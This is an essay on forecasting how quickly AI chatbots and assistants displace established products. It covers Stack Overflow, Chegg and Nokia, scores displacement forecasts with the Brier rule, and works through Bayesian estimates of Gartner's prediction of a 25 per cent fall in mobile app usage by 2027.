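Nobody can yet say who was right about business software. One company's good quarter, reported during the panic, is weak evidence. Renewals in 2027 and 2028 would be a useful check, because most customers will by then have had a chance to compare agents with their current software.

### Wide use and little replacement

People have adopted AI very quickly. Nearly 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, according to a survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming. Adoption was higher among programmers. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84 per cent of respondents used AI tools in their work or planned to, up from 76 per cent a year earlier, and 51 per cent of professional developers used them every day.

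The survey probably indicates the direction fairly well, but not the exact share. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), respondents chose to take part and may not represent developers worldwide. They also hear about the survey mostly through Stack Overflow, which many of the most enthusiastic AI users had stopped visiting by 2025.

The same survey shows that little of this use replaced existing products. About three-quarters of respondents worked in Visual Studio Code, the free Microsoft editor that had led before ChatGPT, and about 18 per cent used Cursor, the best-known editor built around AI. Microsoft had added AI to its own editor, so programmers could adopt AI without switching editors. Search shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Four years after ChatGPT's release, the clearest cases of AI displacing established products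 are a homework service and a website for programmers' questions, both small compared with search, office software or mainframes.

### Features that the fast cases share

It would help a forecaster to recognise a vulnerable leader in advance. The likely signs are that users can try the rival free or cheaply, have no data to move, are bound by no contract, choose afresh each time, and need nothing else to make the rival useful. A further sign is that the leader's profits discourage it from responding. The table compares the fast cases with three in which the leader held on, using the four signs that are easiest to check:

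| Leader and rival | Free or cheap to try | No data to move | No contract | Chosen afresh each time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, chatbots | yes | yes | yes | yes | Questions down 92% in three years |
| Chegg, chatbots | yes | yes | monthly | monthly | Revenue down 65% in two years |
| Nokia, iPhone and Android | no | some | often two years | every few years | Lost first place in four years |
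| Mechanical registers, electronic | no | little | yes | no | 90% to 10% of sales in four years |
| Google, Bing | yes | yes | yes | yes | Kept about 90% of searches |
| Reddit advice forums, chatbots | yes | yes | yes | yes | No measurable decline |
| Texas utility, new suppliers | yes | yes | yes | no | Kept over 60% after four years |

Google and Reddit showed every sign in the table but lost almost nothing. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compares 26 forums where people ask for practical advice, on subjects such as law, money and computer trouble, with 90 hobby forums. Posts in the advice forums rose by 5.1 per cent relative to the hobby forums in the six months after ChatGPT's release, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4 per cent. A rise in AI-written posts could have hidden a decline in human ones, but Ibrahim and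 Zaki estimate that the AI-written share grew by only two to three percentage points more in the advice forums than in the hobby forums.

Ibrahim and Zaki also ran their analysis on 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and often found "effects" as large as those in published studies, because different kinds of forum were already growing at different rates. This is a good reason to doubt an estimate of 10 or 25 per cent over a few months, including the one for Stack Overflow. These differences in growth cannot explain a fall of 92 per cent, because even the fastest drift they mention, 18 per cent a year, would amount to 45 per cent over three years.

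Free trials matter less than they seem to. Bing was always free to try, but few Google users tried it until they were paid to. A cheap trial is not necessary either, since people bought the iPhone for several hundred dollars after trying a friend's.

Households in Texas could switch suppliers without ending a contract or transferring data, but this did little to help the new suppliers because most households never looked at their offers. A contract with an end date can even speed up change. Mobile operators offered a new phone when a contract ran out, usually after two years, which made customers look at what was on sale.

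Whether customers have to choose again each time is a better sign of how quickly a leader can fall for durable goods than for products people use out of habit. Nokia's customers had to pick a new phone every few years. People could choose a different search engine for every search, but most use whatever is already there. Cash registers are an exception of the opposite kind, because they lasted for many years but sales of new ones still switched to a new type within four years.

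The most reliable of these signs has been that everything the new product depends on already exists. Chatbots needed only a web browser, while no lithography tool that required new masks or resists displaced its predecessor in less than eleven years. The I-line tool needed almost nothing new but still took seven years, because the old tool kept improving. The iPhone sold well in its first year without any apps from outside developers.

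The argument that leaders will protect their profits rather than respond to a rival has failed most clearly with Google. Buchheit expected Google to protect its advertising, but it put AI answers above its own links. Charles Schwab likewise gave up its commissions. Chegg also tried to respond, announcing a study assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, called CheggMate, in April 2023. It kept losing students, who could get much the same help from ChatGPT directly. A leader's willingness to respond therefore matters less than whether it has something the rival lacks, such as Google's place in the browser or Schwab's customer accounts.

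The difference in outcome between Stack Overflow and Reddit is the hardest to explain. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found that questions fell on Stack Overflow but not in Reddit forums on the same programming topics. They suggest that people go to Reddit partly for company, whereas Stack Overflow's rules discourage conversation. Ibrahim and Zaki's result makes that explanation less convincing, because forums for plain factual advice held up as well. Stack Overflow's users also had more reason to leave. In a sample of 968 posts by newcomers, 49 per cent were closed, got no response or received low scores without explanation, while a chatbot replied to every question at once. Forecasters would have learned more about the site's prospects by asking newcomers how it treated them than by comparing the quality of the answers.

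## How a wrong speed spoils a forecast, with a worked example

Suppose that a forecaster mistakes a market like Google's for one like Nokia's. The incumbent's true chance of losing first place is 8 per cent a year, but the forecaster puts it at 30 per cent. The true chance of displacement within three years is 1 − 0.92³, or 22 per cent, but the forecast is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 per cent. The forecaster is right that the incumbent will probably lose first place eventually, since the true chance passes one half in the ninth year.

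### What the mistake costs in accuracy

The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared gap between the forecast probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. (Some tournaments also add the same sum for "no", which doubles every score.) If the true chance is q, the average score over many similar markets is

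q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right applies even to a forecaster who knows the true chance, because nobody knows how a particular market will turn out. The second term is the penalty for being wrong about the chance. With q at 0.22, the accurate forecaster has an average score of 0.17 and the one who says 66 per cent averages 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50 per cent every time.

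| Years ahead | True chance | Forecast | Added penalty for the wrong speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 30% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 22% | 66% | 0.19 |
| 5 | 34% | 83% | 0.24 |
| 10 | 57% | 97% | 0.16 |
| 20 | 81% | over 99% | 0.04 |

The mistake does most harm about five years ahead and hardly matters at twenty, when both forecasters expect the incumbent to have fallen.

A single result cannot show which forecaster was better. If the incumbent falls within three years, the forecaster who said 66 per cent scores 0.12, which is better than the accurate forecaster's 0.61. It takes about fifteen independent forecasts of this kind for the accurate forecaster's lead to reach twice its standard error.

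### Chains of steps

People often forecast a date by reasoning through the steps required. For an AI assistant to take over a customer's food orders, it has to be good enough at ordering and run on the customer's phone. The delivery company has to let the assistant into its app, and the customer has to trust it with a bank card and keep using it after the novelty wears off. If each of the five steps has a 70 per cent chance of happening within three years, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent.

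Multiplying the five 70 per cent chances, which gives 17 per cent, is correct if the steps are independent, or if each 70 per cent already assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The result is too low if one cause drives all the steps. Suppose assistants are equally likely to turn out very good, making each step 90 per cent likely, or mediocre, making each 50 per cent likely. Each step is still 70 per cent likely on average, but the chance of all five is 31 per cent. If the steps always succeed or fail together, it is 70 per cent. Success at one step can also make another less likely. A delivery company might block assistants because customers had begun to trust them with orders, and the chance of all five would then be below 17 per cent.

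A sceptic can also abuse the method by splitting the same process into ten steps at 70 per cent each, which lowers the forecast to 3 per cent although the market is unchanged. Some steps also turn out to be unnecessary. Immersion lithography, for example, let chipmakers skip DUV 157. A forecaster should therefore estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, then add the probability of reaching the same result by any other route.

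### Predictions that depend on the date

Other people then base decisions on the 66 per cent. A start-up that expects to earn $100 million a year once it has beaten the incumbent will budget for $66 million in the third year, when $22 million would be the right average. It will hire for the larger figure and later lay off many of those people. A customer who expects the incumbent's product to disappear will refuse a cheaper three-year contract and pay the higher one-year price every year. A college that had closed its COBOL course in 1991 because of Alsop's date would have stopped training programmers whom banks still needed thirty years later.

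A profit forecast can also go wrong by assuming that change will come too fast. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2030 software companies that add AI to old products without redesigning them will face "margin compression of up to 80%". That requires customers' AI agents to bypass the old software within four years. A company could accept that agents will bypass its software, doubt that it will happen that soon, and sensibly keep selling its old product for longer.

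A wrong speed can reverse some decisions. A competition authority might leave a dominant firm alone if it thinks rivals are more likely than not to unseat it within three years. It would do nothing if it put that probability at 66 per cent, and step in if it put it at 22. Courts have already had to weigh such expectations. The American judge Amit Mehta had ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser, and wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case.

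A founder or investor who correctly predicts that an incumbent will fall can still lose money by overestimating the speed. In the market with the 8 per cent hazard, a start-up with enough cash for four years has a 28 per cent chance of seeing the incumbent fall before the money runs out. Its founders would put that chance at 76 per cent if they believed in the faster rate. An investor might instead sell the incumbent's shares short at $100, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. If the shares drop to $20 when the incumbent falls and otherwise rise by 8 per cent a year, an investor who believes the incumbent has a 66 per cent chance of falling within three years expects to gain $44 a share over that period. The true average is a loss of about $3, before any fee for borrowing the shares.

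Commentators lose credibility in a similar way. One who predicts every three years that this incumbent will fall within the next three has a 47 per cent chance of being wrong at least three times in a row, and few people may still be listening when the prediction comes true.

### Gartner's forecast for mobile apps

On 15 January 2025 Gartner (2025) predicted that mobile app usage would decrease by 25 per cent by 2027 because smartphone users would turn to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Google Gemini for many functions. As of December 2026, the deadline has not passed. Gartner gave no starting year and no measure of usage, so a forecaster has to choose both before assigning the prediction a probability.

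Hours are a better measure than the number of times people open an app. Google's Gemini can already carry out some tasks by opening an app on a virtual screen and tapping through it, and it stops before checkout for the user to confirm, as Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, explains. A count of app launches might include such an order even though the customer hardly looked at the app. The following terms are reasonably generous to Gartner:

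- **Measure:** total hours that people spend in mobile apps worldwide, as estimated by the data firm Sensor Tower.
- **Starting point:** the whole of 2024, the last full year before the forecast.
- **Deadline:** the whole of 2027, which is the later reading of "by 2027".
- **Cause:** any fall of 25 per cent counts, unless something other than assistants clearly explains it.

The last condition matters because app use can drop for unrelated reasons. Americans' mobile game sessions over the Thanksgiving weekend of 2026 were 18.7 per cent below the previous year's, according to figures from the analytics firm AppsFlyer in Mobilegamer.biz's *Data digest* (2026). The console game Grand Theft Auto VI had come out a week earlier. Spending inside mobile games rose 37.2 per cent from Thursday to Saturday, so revenue would have been a misleading measure of usage.

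### The latest usage data

According to Sensor Tower's *State of Mobile 2026* (2026), people spent 5.3 trillion hours in apps in 2025, 3.8 per cent more than in 2024. The average user spent 3.6 hours a day, up 1.1 per cent, and used 34 different apps a month, up 5.4 per cent. The total leaves out Chinese Android phones, and time fell in several of the largest markets. Even so, overall app use rose in the first year after Gartner forecast a decline.

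Sensor Tower's growth rate implies about 5.1 trillion hours in 2024, so Gartner's forecast will be correct only if the 2027 total is 3.8 trillion or less. That is 28 per cent below the 2025 figure, so the total would have to fall by 15 per cent a year for two years.

Nobody has yet published total hours for 2026. *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (吳, 2026) reports Sensor Tower's figures for the third quarter, when downloads were 0.1 per cent higher than a year earlier and spending inside apps was 4.4 per cent higher. Neither figure measures hours, but a collapse in use would probably have shown up in at least one of them.

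The way people divide those hours is an even bigger obstacle. Social media took nearly 2.5 trillion of the 5.3 trillion hours in 2025, and people don't delegate watching videos to an assistant. If social media time stays level, time in all other apps has to fall by more than half for the forecast to hold.

Assistants are growing very fast from a small base. *Why AI Leaders Are So Focused On Image Generation* (Greider, 2026) reports that people spent over 48 billion hours in AI apps in 2025, about 1 per cent of all app time. Sensor Tower (2026) projected 36 billion hours for the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year before. If people spend 160 billion hours in AI apps in 2027, roughly double the likely total for 2026, each of those hours would have to replace about ten hours in other apps for the forecast to hold. An assistant might save that much time on booking a taxi, but is unlikely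 to do so across everything people do on their phones. Social media also gained more hours than AI in 2025, 108.0 billion against 30.3 billion, according to EMARKETER's *GenAI was 2025's fastest-rising app category*.

### A reference class and a starting probability

Gartner's forecast covers every app at once, so Stack Overflow, Chegg and Nokia are poor comparisons, even though each lost a large part of its business quickly. People who gave up their Nokias bought other phones, and total phone use went up.

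A closer class is dated forecasts that a whole category of technology would soon lose much of its use to something new. It includes Alsop's forecast for mainframes, the chip industry's call for a successor to optical lithography by 2002, and Gartner's forecast for search. The fourth case is nearly the same forecast as the one in question. In 2016 Gartner estimated that within four years 20 per cent of phone interactions would go through assistants such as Siri, which would take over jobs from many apps (Darrow, 2016, *Why Smartphone Virtual Assistants Will Be Taking Over for Your Apps Soon*). Nobody seems to have counted the interactions in 2020, but people still did most things on their phones through apps.

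None of the four forecasts, read plainly, came true on time. Zero would be too low a base rate, since four cases are very few and people remember such forecasts partly because they failed. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives a base rate of 1 in 6, or 17 per cent.

### Adjusting the estimate

It is easiest to adjust in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A chance of 17 per cent is odds of 0.2. For each new piece of evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by

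chance of seeing the evidence if the forecast is going to come true / chance of seeing it if not

App time grew in 2025. That might happen one time in five if a 25 per cent fall by 2027 were coming, and nine times in ten otherwise, so the growth multiplies the odds of that fall by 0.2/0.9, or 0.22. The third-quarter figures are weaker evidence and halve the resulting odds. The remaining factors in the table cover what could change during 2027. They are rough judgements, and another forecaster might set them differently.

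| Consideration | Multiply the odds by | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Four similar forecasts, none on time | – | 17% |
| App time grew in 2025 | 0.22 | 4.3% |
| Downloads and spending did not fall in the third quarter of 2026 | 0.5 | 2.2% |
| Switching costs | 1.5 | 3.2% |
| Complements | 0.5 | 1.6% |
| Defaults | 1.2 | 2.0% |
| The incumbents' response | 0.6 | 1.2% |

Low switching costs support Gartner's forecast, because people have no contract to end and can try an assistant while keeping their apps. Google has also dropped the $19.99 charge for a Gemini task mode in six countries, according to *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026).

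The need for complements is the main thing slowing displacement, because an assistant can act for its user only if it has access to the apps or shops involved. Gemini's automation worked with six apps in March 2026, and Siddiqui found 134 on Google's list by November, 20 of them only in a test version of Android. That is quick progress, but some listed apps, including Microsoft Word, did not yet work with it. In India it could order through Zomato but not through its rival Swiggy. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* that in Britain, India and Japan it was a beta for adults with one of a few recent phone models. App developers have two to three years to move to the framework that Apple's new Siri needs, according to Tech Times' *WWDC 2026* (2026).

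Apple and Google could change this suddenly, because they choose which assistant a phone comes with by default. But Apple's schedule leaves little time before a 2027 deadline. Citing Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, Faisal (2026) reports in *Apple Rolls Out Siri AI Across Eight Apps* that Apple put the new Siri into eight of its own apps in November 2026, and that its fully autonomous agent may not arrive before late 2027.

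Many of the incumbents here, the companies that make apps, are adding their own assistants, such as Amazon's Rufus and Walmart's Sparky. A shopper who talks to Rufus is still spending time in Amazon's app. Apple has also discussed a store for AI agents that could install a companion agent along with each app, according to Levytam (2026), in *Apple Considers an App Store for AI Agents [Gurman]*. App makers would then keep their customers even if those customers spent fewer hours in the apps.

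The final estimate is about 1 per cent. Together, the adjustments multiply the odds by 0.06, so even someone who started at 50 per cent would end at about 6 per cent.

Sensor Tower published its 2025 totals in January 2026. If it keeps to that schedule, its 2026 total will soon be the best test of the estimate. A drop of 5 per cent or more would justify multiplying the odds by about ten, raising the estimate to 11 per cent. Other reasons to revise it would be records of individual users showing that people who take up an assistant cut their time in other apps by a fifth or more, or an autonomous Siri that arrived early and ran on older iPhones.

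A retailer may care more about shopping apps alone, which could lose users' time much sooner than apps as a whole. Time spent in retail apps fell in 2025. Sensor Tower's *Boosted by Gen-AI Services, Consumers Spent More Money in Apps than Games* (2026) attributes the fall partly to slower expansion by the shopping companies Temu and SHEIN, so it isn't yet good evidence of a switch to assistants.

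In its announcement, Gartner also says that the fall in usage would make app development cheaper, and that companies would lose customer data and reach fewer people with push notifications. A marketing chief who treats these as separate risks is counting one unlikely event three times. Gartner's advice to "begin scenario planning" is reasonable even for an unlikely event, but cutting the app budget in 2025 would have been harder to defend.

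### The cost of always predicting no change

A forecaster who gave every displacement a probability of zero would get a good Brier score. In the market with the 8 per cent hazard, that forecast averages 0.22 over three years, far better than the 0.36 of the forecaster who expected a fast fall. Over one year, at the recent rate at which firms drop out of their industry's top four, it averages 0.026, barely worse than the 0.025 of a forecaster who knew that rate exactly. The same habit can produce a respectable record on public forecasting sites, where most questions resolve "no".

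But it misses every leader that does fall, as Nokia and Stack Overflow did, and the score leaves out the cost of those misses. Suppose a company depends on the leaders of 100 markets, three of which will lose their place this year. Each fall costs the company $30 million if it is unprepared, and preparing for one costs $1 million. An analyst who studies the markets picks out 20 leaders that look fragile and gives each a 10 per cent chance of falling. She gives each of the other 80 a 1.25 per cent chance. Two of the three leaders that fall are among her 20.

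| Strategy | Brier score | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Say "no change" everywhere | 0.030 | $90 million |
| Prepare in the 20 fragile markets | 0.028 | $50 million |
| Prepare in all 100 markets | – | $100 million |

The analyst's score is only 0.002 better, but the company saves $40 million. A manager who counted only hits and misses would judge the analyst wrong about 18 of the 20 fragile markets and might well stop listening. The logarithmic score, a stricter measure, gives a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of zero chance of displacement therefore receives an infinite penalty the first time an incumbent falls.

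### Giving a distribution over dates

A forecaster can guard against both errors by stating a chance for each of several dates instead of naming one. For app time to fall at least 25 per cent below its 2024 level, the 1 per cent for 2027 could be the start of a series like this one:

| Period | Assumed chance per year | Chance that it has happened by the end |
|---|---|---|
| To 2027 | – | 1% |
| 2028 | 3% | 4% |
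| 2029–30 | 6% | 15% |
| 2031–35 | 7% | 41% |
| 2036–45 | 4% | 61% |

These rates are also judgements. They rise as autonomous assistants reach most phones and developers finish adapting their apps. They fall later because, if the drop hadn't happened after years of capable assistants, something lasting would probably be preventing it. The remaining 39 per cent is the chance that the drop hasn't happened by 2045, and social media is the main reason it is so large.

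The series can guide a decision that someone relying on a single date would get wrong. Suppose a retailer is considering an app that would earn $1 million a year from 2028 to 2037, and assume pessimistically that the earnings stop for good in the year app time falls by a quarter. A retailer who trusts Gartner's date would pay nothing for the app, and one who expects no change would pay up to $10 million. Weighting each year's earnings by the chance that the fall hasn't yet happened gives $7.3 million, ignoring interest. The first three years account for $2.7 million of that, so the retailer could build a smaller version that earns back its cost by 2030 and check the usage figures each January before spending more.
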